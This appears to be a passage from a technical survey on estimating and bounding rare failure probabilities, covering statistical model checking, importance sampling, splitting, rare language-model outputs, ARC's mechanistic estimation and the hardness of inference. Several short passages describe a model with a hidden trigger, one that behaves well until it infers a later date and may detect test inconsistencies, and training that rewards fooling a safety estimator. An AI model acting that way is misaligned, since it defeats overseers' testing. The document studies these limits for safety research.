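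Researchers still use the affected tools. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies MultiVeStA to a simulation of neighborhood segregation in which a language model makes some of one resident's decisions. The paper describes its results as having explicit statistical guarantees. If MultiVeStA still has the default listed in the audit, those guarantees hold only in the limit.

Budde and colleagues repeated each analysis 5,000 times on 44 benchmark problems, which concerned average costs rather than probabilities. The normal interval's coverage was significantly below its stated confidence of 95% on ten problems, with a minimum of 90.8%. Chow–Robbins fell significantly short on 16 problems, with a minimum of 72.3%. Hoeffding's inequality never fell short, but when the analysis had to reach a fixed precision with it, 39 of the 44 problems did not finish within ten minutes.

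### Why normal intervals fail near zero

The shortfalls are much worse when failures are rare. The Wald interval is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If no run fails, both p̂ and the margin are zero, and the tester concludes with "95% confidence" that failure is impossible. The Student's t interval in PRISM's manual has the same flaw, because its width is proportional to the square root of the estimated variance, which is also zero when no run fails.

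Budde and colleagues tested the normal interval on an outcome with probability one in 1,000, using 500 runs. Its coverage was about 39%, because 500 runs miss the outcome 61% of the time and every miss produces an interval containing only zero. For a one-in-a-million outcome and 1,000 runs, the coverage would be about 0.1%. Nearly all the errors are underestimates, so they make the system look safer than it is.

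Other unsound intervals exceed their stated error rate by much less. After n clean runs, a one-sided Wilson bound at 95% confidence is about 2.7/n, compared with 3/n for Clopper–Pearson. A system whose failure probability is just above 2.7/n produces n clean runs about 6.7% of the time, so the error rate is 6.7% instead of 5%.

### Runs that never settle

If a property has a time limit, simulating a run up to that limit always shows whether the property holds on that run. If there is no time limit, a run that has been harmless so far may still cause harm later. In the pump model, the probability that both pumps will eventually be down on the same day is 1, but a tester who stops every run after a year and counts the undecided ones as harmless would estimate it at 0.0011.

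Hérault and colleagues cut runs off in this way and prove that the cut can only lower the probability of a property that stays true once it has become true. This is safe for showing that a message will eventually arrive, but it can understate the chance of an accident. Longer runs reduce the error, but the length needed can grow exponentially with the number of states. PRISM stops each run after 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if any run is still undecided. A tester who wants a sound upper bound can count undecided runs as failures. For the pumps, that bound would be 1, which is the correct value.

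The tool can settle more runs if it detects when a run has entered a group of states that it can't leave. If the group contains no harmful state, the run will never reach one. In most verification models, each such group is a single state that leads only to itself, and MODES relies on this. For other models, tools can use statistical tests like those in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015). If every possible step in the model has a probability of at least 0.01 and a state has an exit from the group, a run will miss that exit on 299 successive visits to the state less than 5% of the time. The tool has to store which states it has visited, and its total error rate must include the chance that these tests are wrong.

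### Expected costs

Some harms vary in size, so the tester may want to bound the average harm, such as the expected number of deaths. Sampling alone can't do this if the harm has no maximum. An outcome with probability one in a billion and a trillion units of harm adds 1,000 units to the average, but a set of a million runs has a 99.9% chance of missing it.

If every cost lies between 0 and a known maximum b, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Let F(x) be the probability that a run costs at most x, and let F̂(x) be the share of n simulated runs that do. Then

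P(sup |F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²),

where sup is the largest gap at any x. A single margin ε therefore covers all cost thresholds at once. To bound the average from above, the tool takes the cheapest share ε of the runs, replaces their costs with b and averages again. The full interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. On the 44 benchmark problems, Hoeffding's was typically 1.72 times as wide.

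The upper bound doesn't improve for rare catastrophes. If all 1,000 runs have zero cost, both inequalities bound the average at 4.3% of b with 95% confidence. Clopper–Pearson gives a tighter bound here, since it limits the probability of any cost to 0.3% and the average is therefore at most 0.3% of b. The inequality is still useful for other summaries. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) applies it to quantiles and to conditional value at risk, the average cost in the worst x% of cases.

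When the property has a time limit, the tool can calculate b from the number of steps and the largest cost per step. Without a time limit, the cost of a run can be arbitrarily large, even if the average is finite. Budde and colleagues prove that the number of states, the smallest step probability and the largest cost per step are enough to derive an upper bound on the average. But for a five-state chain whose smallest step probability is 0.05, their construction involves runs of more than 500 million steps. For properties without a time limit, MODES reports only a lower bound.

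### Exhaustive calculation

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability of harm without sampling. For each state, it sets the probability of eventually reaching harm equal to the average of the probabilities at the next states, weighted by the chance of each step, and it solves these equations together. With a time limit, it can work backward from the last step. For the pumps, 365 rounds of arithmetic on three numbers give a probability of 0.0011. A one-in-a-billion event requires no more states than a common one, so the sampling requirement of 3/p runs doesn't apply.

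The time and memory needed for exhaustive checking depend on the number of states, which usually grows exponentially with the number of components. Hérault and colleagues compared exhaustive checking with sampling on a protocol for philosophers who share forks at a round table. With three philosophers, PRISM's exhaustive method took 0.4 seconds and sampling took 35 seconds. With 25 philosophers, the model had about 10²⁴ states. PRISM could store it in compressed form but took 41 minutes, while sampling took nine minutes. With 30, PRISM ran out of memory on a computer with 512 megabytes. Sampling handled 100 philosophers in 2.3 hours, with an additive error of 0.01.

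Exhaustive methods can also find the worst case over choices to which the model assigns no probabilities, such as an attacker's moves. A model with such choices is a Markov decision process. PRISM's simulator makes these choices uniformly at random and displays a warning. Suppose an attacker makes 20 yes-or-no choices and only one sequence causes harm. The simulated probability of harm would be about one in a million, but an attacker who knows the sequence succeeds every time. Even a perfect statistical bound on the simulated probability would therefore not bound the risk from that attacker.

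### Interval iteration

Large models usually require an iterative solution, and the standard method, value iteration, has an unsound stopping rule. The computed values rise from zero, so stopping early gives too low an estimate of the probability of harm.

*Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) tested how often this happens. On a 41-state example with a true probability of 0.5, PRISM returned 0.1943 and another tool, MRMC, returned 0. On 294 standard benchmarks, 67 results missed the intended precision of 10⁻⁶, but none was off by more than 0.01. The most worrying case was a simplified model of a real error handler, for which value iteration gave 0.3286 instead of about 0.6871.

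*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) fixes the stopping rule by adding a second sequence that starts from 1 and applies the same update. The true value always lies between the two sequences, and the tool stops when they are within a chosen tolerance of each other. For the machine that eventually breaks with probability one half, value iteration stopped after one step and returned one in a million. With the same tolerance of 0.00001, interval iteration takes about 5.8 million steps and returns an interval of that width around one half. If the user stops it early, the upper sequence still gives a valid upper bound, though perhaps a loose one.

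The upper sequence can get stuck if the model allows endless waiting. A state where waiting is an option keeps the value 1, because waiting leads back to a state with value 1. Haddad and Monmege therefore first merge groups of states in which a run could circulate indefinitely. In Baier and colleagues' experiments, the extra computing time was generally modest.

Rounding can still push a computed upper bound below the true value. To prevent this, Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, round lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every operation. They verified both the algorithm and the low-level code with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. They report that the published pseudocode of another sound method has an omission that affects one of 78 benchmark models. They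 also report that an earlier implementation of interval iteration for expected costs never converges on some inputs. Their verified version is about as fast as the best unverified tools.

These calculations all require known step probabilities. If the tester has only estimates from data, she can put a confidence interval around each estimate, dividing the total allowed error rate among the intervals, and compute the worst case over all values in them. Haddad and Monmege extend interval iteration to models whose step probabilities are given as intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues improve the statistics for the individual intervals, and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses confidence sequences when data keep arriving.

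## Estimating rare events with importance sampling, splitting and network weights

Showing by plain sampling that a failure probability is below p takes about 3/p runs without a failure, and almost all of those runs cover ordinary situations. Rare-event simulation concentrates on the situations most likely to cause a failure, then corrects the estimate for that bias. It can estimate a probability of one in a billion from a few thousand runs. The estimate is reliable only if the sampler reaches every important kind of failure, and the samples seldom show when it has missed one.

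### Importance sampling

Suppose a flight controller fails if a sensor reads more than six standard deviations too high, and the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution. We know from statistical tables that the probability p of a failure is about one in a billion, so we can easily use this example to test a sampling method.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a substitute distribution, the proposal, under which failures are common. Let P(x) be the real probability of input x, let Q(x) be its probability under the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) gives

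p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x).

The second sum is the average value of [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x) when x comes from the proposal. With n draws x₁, …, xₙ, the estimate is therefore

p̂ = (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] · h(xᵢ).

The fraction P(x)/Q(x) is the likelihood ratio. A failure that the proposal makes a thousand times more common counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal gives a positive probability to every failure that can happen.

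For the sensor, the engineer can move the bell curve's center to 6. About half of her draws are then failures. A failure at x has a likelihood ratio of exp(18 − 6x), which is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 6 and smaller for larger x. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 2.6% of p. Plain sampling would need about 1.5 trillion draws to match that precision.

The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every likelihood ratio would then equal the failure probability p, so a single draw would give p exactly, but building this proposal requires already knowing p and all the failures. The cross-entropy method approximates the ideal proposal in rounds, each time moving its proposal toward the failures and near-failures from the previous round.

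### Multilevel splitting

Splitting doesn't use likelihood ratios. It needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input comes to causing a failure, with failure at s ≥ τ. The engineer sets thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ. An input that reaches one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so

P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

The tool starts with N random inputs and records the share that reach L₁. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until it has N inputs again. It then moves each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the score below L₁, so that the copies spread out over the inputs above that threshold. The share of these copies that reach L₂ estimates the second factor. The tool repeats this process for each threshold up to τ, then multiplies the shares to get the final estimate.

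Nine factors of 0.1 multiply to a probability p of one in a billion. With 1,000 inputs at each level, or 9,000 in all, the standard error would be about 29% of p if the inputs at each level were independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) notes that an idealized form of the method, which picks the thresholds as it goes, is unbiased. In practice, the copies may take too few steps to spread out, and so stay near the few inputs they came from.

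### Why an unbiased estimate gives no upper bound

Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. The chance that it reaches c times its average is at most 1/c. The average of an unbiased estimate p̂ is p, so

P(p̂ ≥ p/α) ≤ α.

With confidence 1 − α, p is therefore greater than αp̂, which is only a lower bound. For example, if the estimate is one in a billion, p is above one in 20 billion with 95% confidence.

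There is no matching inequality in the other direction. An unbiased estimate can be too low almost every time, as long as it is occasionally far too high, like the estimate of the engineer who watched 1,000 runs for a one-in-a-million fault.

The engineer could derive an upper bound if she knew the estimate's true variance or the largest value the estimate could take. But she usually calculates the variance from the same samples as the estimate, so a failure missing from those samples is left out of both.

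### A failure region that the sampler misses

Suppose the controller also fails if the sensor reads more than 4.75 standard deviations too low. This has a probability of about one in a million, so p is now about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. The engineer doesn't know about the second kind of failure, so she still centers her proposal at 6. The chance that a draw falls below −4.75 is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, so her 10,000 draws will not include one. She reports a failure probability of one in a billion with a standard error of 2.6%, but the true value is about a thousand times higher.

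Her estimate is still unbiased. Draws below −4.75 would have likelihood ratios above 10²⁰ and would bring the average up to the right value if she could make enough of them. But with any number of extra draws she could practically make, the reported error shrinks while the estimate stays a thousand times too low.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the relative error measured from the samples very probably grows only moderately. They also tested common methods on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions and probabilities as small as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one region. Its estimates were about 50% too low, but its measured relative error was below 5% in all but the rarest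 case. Adaptive splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. These errors are modest only because missing one region did not remove most of the probability.

### Capped likelihood ratios

An upper bound survives if the likelihood ratio is at most some known number W for every input that could cause a failure. Replacing each ratio by W can only increase the sum:

p = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x) ≤ W · Σ Q(x) h(x) = W · q,

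where q is the failure probability under the proposal. Multiplying a sound upper bound on q by W gives a sound upper bound on p. The engineer can often do better by keeping the individual ratios. Each term in the estimate lies between 0 and W, so after dividing by W she can apply the relative Chernoff inequality or another bound for scores from 0 to 1.

She can always get a cap by drawing half her inputs from the real distribution and half from the shifted bell curve, because Q(x) is then at least half of P(x) everywhere, so W is 2. But her 10,000 draws will almost certainly miss the low readings, and if they do, her 95% upper bound is about 0.0012. The same inequality would give 0.0006 for plain sampling with 10,000 clean draws.

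Without further knowledge, no proposal can beat plain sampling in the worst case. Divide the possible inputs into a million groups, each with a real probability of one in a million. Any proposal's probabilities for these groups add up to 1, so at least one group gets a probability of one in a million or less. If all the failures are in that group, finding one takes, on average, at least as many draws as plain sampling would.

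The cap on the importance weights reduces the number of draws only if it is below 1, which requires a proof that some inputs are harmless. Sampling only from the remaining inputs gives a cap equal to their total probability. This is why combining sampling with proof, as in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, needs fewer draws.

Useful caps on the likelihood ratio are hard to get for text. Angell and colleagues sample answers from a proposal that mixes the model under test with a modified version at each token (a word or part of a word). If the original model has a weight of one half, the likelihood ratio is at most 2 per token, so the cap for a 100-token answer is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. That cap is enough to make the estimate unbiased, but the upper bound it gives is vacuous.

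### Covering the whole failure set

For normally distributed inputs, an engineer can get a cap far below 1 if she knows where every failure region begins. In the sensor example, the most likely failures on the two sides, called the dominating points, are at 6 and −4.75. With several independent inputs, measured in standard deviations, she draws a flat boundary through each dominating point, at right angles to the line from the average input to that point. The dominating points cover the failure set if every failure lies on the far side of at least one boundary.

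A bell curve centered on a dominating point at distance d gives a likelihood ratio of at most exp(−d²/2) beyond that point's boundary. In one dimension, the ratio is exp(d²/2 − dx), and x is at least d beyond the boundary. If the proposal chooses among m such curves with equal probability, the ratio for any failure is at most m · exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the nearest dominating point. For the sensor, this limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is also a valid upper bound on p before she draws any samples.

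The table compares four ways to make 10,000 draws for the sensor, whose true failure probability is 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. The bounds use the relative Chernoff inequality and typical results.

| Proposal | Typical estimate | Valid upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 0 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Bell curve at 6 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 (vacuous) |
| Half real distribution, half bell curve at 6 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
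| Bell curves at 6 and −4.75, all failures known to lie beyond these points | 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last bound is sound and tight, but it depends on knowing that there are no other failures. Arief and colleagues instead assume orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input causes a failure, so does every input that is at least as extreme in every coordinate. One harmless test therefore shows that every input in the box between it and the origin is also harmless. Their method counts every input outside these boxes as a failure, so the probability of this enlarged set is an upper bound on p.

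The boxes leave a jagged edge with many dominating points. To simplify this edge, Arief and colleagues train a neural network to separate harmless inputs from failures, then adjust its threshold until the region it treats as harmless lies entirely inside the cleared boxes. A badly trained network makes the bound looser but doesn't invalidate it. In a simulation of a self-driving car following another car, the network reduced the dominating points from 5,644 to 42.

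Their theorem guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the estimate is at least (1 − ε)p for a chosen ε, so dividing the estimate by 1 − ε gives an upper bound on p. The theorem gives the rate at which the required number of draws grows as p shrinks, but not the constants. The driving test also doesn't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. Its inputs are 15 random accelerations of the car in front over one minute, and Arief and colleagues describe the task only as close to monotone. If a crash lies inside a box that the method has cleared, the estimate can be too low.

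### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) posed the problem of low probability estimation for language models. Wu and Hilton tested three small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight artificial distributions of short texts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token as the most likely next token.

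For each model and distribution, the researchers ran the model on about 4.3 billion random texts to obtain reference probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had a budget of 65,536 model runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling, with proposals that favored texts likely to produce the target token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, takes the model's final activations for each text, which are numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so a sample of n texts gives n² artificial cases. Importance sampling was the most accurate overall, followed by quadratic logit decomposition.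 Fitting a simple bell curve was barely better than always guessing the same number.

Importance sampling often returned zero because it had found no text that produced the target token. Wu and Hilton point out that this search can be infeasible even when the probability is easy to estimate. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but treating the codes as random still gives a good estimate of that code's probability. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in its input, but the model might detect other inconsistencies and continue to behave well.

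Estimates of zero also make it harder to compare methods. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ by p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, one ten times too low scores 6.7, and an estimate of zero scores infinity. To avoid infinite scores, they adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities for a real rare failure. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

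The choice of how heavily to penalize underestimates relative to overestimates changes which method looks best. Parulekar and Liu developed a version of splitting that works on activations instead of text, and compared it with quadratic logit decomposition on the same three models. When both errors were penalized about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. The decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it tends to overestimate. Its estimates still aren't upper bounds, since nothing guarantees that any particular one is high enough.

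Parulekar and Liu state that their splitting estimates are not certified bounds. The method samples from a distribution fitted to real activations, and it can reach activations that no text produces. The fitted distribution may also have the wrong tails, to which they traced some severe underestimates. The reference values are uncertain too. If the target token has a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion texts produce it only about four times, so the reference probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

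Angell and colleagues study a different source of randomness, the sampling of the model's answers. They fix the request and estimate how often the answers are harmful. For importance sampling, they draw answers from a version of the model altered to give harmful ones more often. They tested five models on 313 requests, comparing estimates from 1,000 answers by the altered model with estimates from 10,000 answers by the original model. In their experiments, importance sampling matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

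This comparison can confirm only the larger probabilities, because it leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 plain answers was harmful. For one request, the importance-sampling estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², but 10,000 harmless answers would support an upper bound no lower than 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the same request but 0.14 for one rewording of it. If the altered model rarely gives some type of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will usually be too low, as it was for the sensor.

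### Extrapolating to the worst query

A developer also needs to know about queries nobody has tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that each test query produces some undesired behavior. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the largest such probability among the many more queries a deployed model receives.

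Let F(τ) be the share of queries whose probability of harm is at most τ. The chance that n independent queries include at least one with a probability of harm above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If only one query in 10,000 is above τ, a developer with 1,000 test queries will probably see none. To estimate F(τ), she has to fit a curve to the largest probabilities of harm in her test set and extend it to τ.

Extreme value theory justifies the shape of the curve only in the limit, and only if the tail is regular enough. Suppose one query in a million contains a trigger that makes the model dangerous. A random set of 1,000 test queries has a 99.9% chance of containing no trigger, and a curve fitted to such a set provides no information about the trigger. Jones and colleagues leave it to later work to test how well the curve fits, model whether the test set captures the tail, and add uncertainty estimates to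 the forecasts.

The inputs to the forecast can also be too low. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by using the probability of one fixed, handwritten answer. If that answer is harmful, its probability can't exceed the total probability of all harmful answers and may be much smaller. Angell and colleagues replace this probability with their importance-sampling estimates.

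They tested the resulting forecasts on 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using a random 30% to predict the worst probabilities in the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request in the 70% also had rewordings in the 30%. Real users, by contrast, would ask about things the developer had not thought of.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wants to estimate the probability of rare failures from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how this could beat sampling. Suppose a program that detects catastrophes raises an alarm only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The alarm then has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about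 three million runs are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions.

The estimate would be far too low if the conditions had a common cause. Suppose one input in a billion contains a phrase that makes all three conditions true. The alarm's probability is then at least 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. The phrase accounts for only a thousandth of each condition's probability, far too little to notice in three million runs. Seeing even two of the conditions hold together would take about a billion runs.

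Without independence, as with the two pumps, the best upper bound the three separate probabilities give on all three conditions occurring together is one in a million, the probability of a single condition. To certify a bound near 10⁻¹⁸, the researchers would need to prove that common causes in the network don't raise the joint probability above that level.

*Competing with sampling* gives a small example of such an error. A circuit outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, where each x is a fair coin flip. Multiplying the probabilities of the two halves, 1/4 each, gives 1/16, but the true probability is 1/8 because both halves use x₂. The researchers hope an algorithm can learn about such shared inputs from a description of the network's structure.

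### The matching sampling principle

The center's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimator with such a description can always do at least as well as random sampling. Let θ be the network's weights, π a description of its structure that is about as long as θ or shorter, and c a randomly chosen context, such as the topic of a question. Let M(c, x) be the network's output in that context on a random input x. The conjecture says that for every kind of network there is an estimator G, and for every θ a description π, such that for every tolerance ε

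E_c[(G − E_x M(c, x))²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

Here E is the average and Var is the variance. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs, and G may take about as much computing time as those runs. G must also be "mechanistic", a term with no formal definition yet. Roughly, its answer must be derived from the structure of the network, without relying on the assumption that unseen cases resemble those already checked.

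Matching the accuracy of sampling achieves very little for rare events. If a failure has probability one in a billion in every context, the variance is also about 10⁻⁹. With a million runs, ε² is 10⁻⁶ and the formula allows a squared error of 10⁻¹⁵. An estimator that always returns zero easily meets this limit, with a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸. The center expects its methods to do much better than the formula requires on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but the conjecture doesn't guarantee this.

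The description π may also be wrong. The center considered requiring G to check π but decided against it, partly because some true facts about a network have no short proof. An estimate that relies on an unchecked description isn't a certificate, even if it is usually accurate.

### Cumulant propagation

The most advanced result so far concerns simple networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron for one given set of weights. Each layer of a multilayer perceptron multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a simple function to each result. The network's inputs are independent and normally distributed.

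Their method, cumulant propagation, summarizes the whole distribution with numbers called cumulants and tracks them through the network. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher-order ones are all zero for a bell curve and measure how far the distribution departs from one. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs. Multiplying by weights changes the cumulants according to an exact formula. The algorithm then approximates the function that follows with a polynomial to calculate approximate new cumulants. Its estimate is the first-order cumulant of the output.

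The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order, so the algorithm keeps only those up to some order K. This works for wide random networks because each value is a sum of many small, nearly unrelated contributions, which makes its distribution close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues found that the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where the width n is the number of values in each layer. They prove that for a fixed number of layers and small enough ε, the best version reaches an average squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial functions between the layers, but the experiments mostly used another function.

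With 256 values per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers and K = 4, they were less efficient than sampling. Efficiency here is measured in arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the current programs often take longer to run than sampling.

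Wu and colleagues also tested rare events, defined as one of the network's values exceeding 3, on 205 random networks. Using about as much arithmetic as it takes to run 5,695 samples, their method had a relative error below 30% at probabilities of around two in a million. With the same amount of arithmetic, sampling does worse than guessing zero at any probability below about one in 5,700. The new method outperformed all the alternatives down to probabilities of roughly two in 100 million.

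### Why average accuracy is no bound for one trained network

The theorem and the reported errors are averages over networks with random weights. For a network actually drawn at random, such an average can give an upper bound. If the average squared error is e², then by Markov's inequality at most 1% of networks have an error above 10e, so the estimate plus 10e is an upper bound with 99% confidence. The theorem doesn't give a value for e, because it describes only how the error shrinks as the width grows.

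Training selects weights for their performance, so a trained network isn't a random draw, and an estimator with a low average error over random networks could still be badly wrong on a trained one. Suppose an estimator is exact for all but one in a billion random networks, and for the exceptions it returns zero when the true failure probability is one half. Its root mean squared error over random networks is only about 0.000016, but training could produce one of the exceptions every time.

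The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges that its methods don't yet cover trained networks. Particular higher-order cumulants can become much more important in these networks, and the algorithm would miss them without extra advice about which ones to track. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that the estimates chain together assumptions that may lack a rigorous justification, and that one false assumption can make an estimate very wrong. It expresses the hope that every such failure has a structural cause that researchers can find and add to the advice. If they find the cause only after the failure, the earlier estimate was still too low.

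The problem is harder because the center plans to estimate a model's probability of catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is small enough. This training rewards weights that lower the estimate, whether or not they make the model safer, so it can favor networks for which the estimate is too low. The estimator would have to remain reliable under this training.

Weights can also hide what a network does. *A Mike's-Eye View* notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs. If a network were scrambled this way, studying its weights would give no advantage over running it. The center therefore plans to follow the training process and record structure as it forms, but it has not yet fully solved any nontrivial case of this problem.

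## Computational hardness and bounds from approximate counting

For a small system with a full description, such as the two pumps, exhaustive calculation can find a one-in-a-billion failure in far fewer than a billion steps. No fast method can do this for every system unless P = NP, which most researchers believe is false. P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one. "Fast" and "quickly" here mean in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

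### Satisfiability inside a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network describes a system as a set of variables, some of which influence others, with no loops of influence. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables that influence it directly. Simulating the system is fast, because a program only has to draw a value for each variable from its table, parents first.

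The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. An example of such a formula is (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c). When each bracket has three terms, as here, the problem is called 3-SAT. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Any such formula can become a Bayesian network. Each of its n variables becomes a fair coin flip. Each bracket becomes a variable that is true exactly when the bracket is true, and a chain of further variables combines the brackets into an alarm that sounds only if all of them are true. Then

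P(alarm) = (number of solutions) / 2ⁿ.

The example has six solutions among eight combinations, so its alarm sounds with probability 0.75. For a formula with n variables, the alarm sounds with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ if there is a solution and never sounds otherwise. A method that can always tell whether an event in a network has a nonzero probability can therefore solve 3-SAT. For a formula with 50 variables and one solution, the probability is about one in a quadrillion, so sampling would almost certainly miss the solution.

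Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference, which means calculating such probabilities without error, is NP-hard, that is, at least as hard as every NP-complete problem.

### Exact, relative-error and additive-error inference

An exact value of P(alarm) shows how many solutions the formula has, as well as whether it has any. Counting solutions is #P-complete, and researchers think these problems are much harder than NP-complete ones.

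Estimating p remains hard even if we allow a relative error, because an estimate within a factor of 1,000 of p is zero exactly when p is zero, and so still decides satisfiability. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that the number of simulation samples needed for a given relative error is finite only if p is above zero, and that determining whether it is finite is itself NP-hard.

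The problem can be hard even when p is obviously positive. Roth (1996), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that approximating the number of solutions is intractable even for monotone formulas, which contain no "not". Suppose an accident happens only if all 40 safety barriers fail, each barrier fails if either of its two components fails, and some barriers share components. The accident is possible, since all the components could fail at once. But no known fast method can approximate its probability for every such arrangement, and one that worked for any number of barriers would imply fast randomized algorithms for all NP-complete problems.

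Sampling easily estimates the unconditional probability of an event to within a small additive error, and the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network. But a small additive error doesn't help much with rare events, and sampling stops working when the user asks for a probability given some evidence, such as the chance of reactor damage given today's instrument readings. The program then has to discard every simulation that doesn't match the readings, which may leave almost none.

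Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that approximating such a conditional probability is NP-hard for any additive error below one half. Adding a coin to the alarm network shows why. The coin lands tails with probability 4⁻ⁿ, and the evidence is that the alarm sounded or the coin landed tails. If the formula has no solution, the coin must have landed tails, so heads has probability zero given the evidence. If there is a solution, the alarm is at least 2ⁿ times as likely as tails, so heads is almost certain. An estimate with an error below one half can distinguish these cases when n is large.

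| Permitted error | Probability of an event | Probability of an event given evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Relative | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Additive | easy, by sampling | NP-hard for errors below 1/2 |

These constructions use probabilities at or very near zero. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, state that approximation "in any sense" is NP-hard for networks that may contain such extreme values. If every entry in every table is at least 0.01, each value of each variable has a probability of at least 0.01, and ordinary sampling can estimate it. But this restriction excludes the rare failures a safety analyst wants to study, unless those failures consist of many variables taking particular values together.

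### What the results rule out

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can give, for every event in every Bayesian network, a valid upper bound that is at most 1,000 times the event's probability p, or any other fixed multiple of it. Allowing the method to use random numbers and have a small chance of error doesn't help unless NP-complete problems have fast randomized algorithms, which is also thought unlikely.

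A method can still be both fast and sound if its bounds are sometimes vacuous. The results also concern networks in general, so they don't show that any particular network is hard. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that some classes of networks take less than exponential time. For example, if the connections form a tree, a program can work through it branch by branch. The running time of the standard exact methods grows exponentially with treewidth, a measure of how far the connections are from forming a tree.

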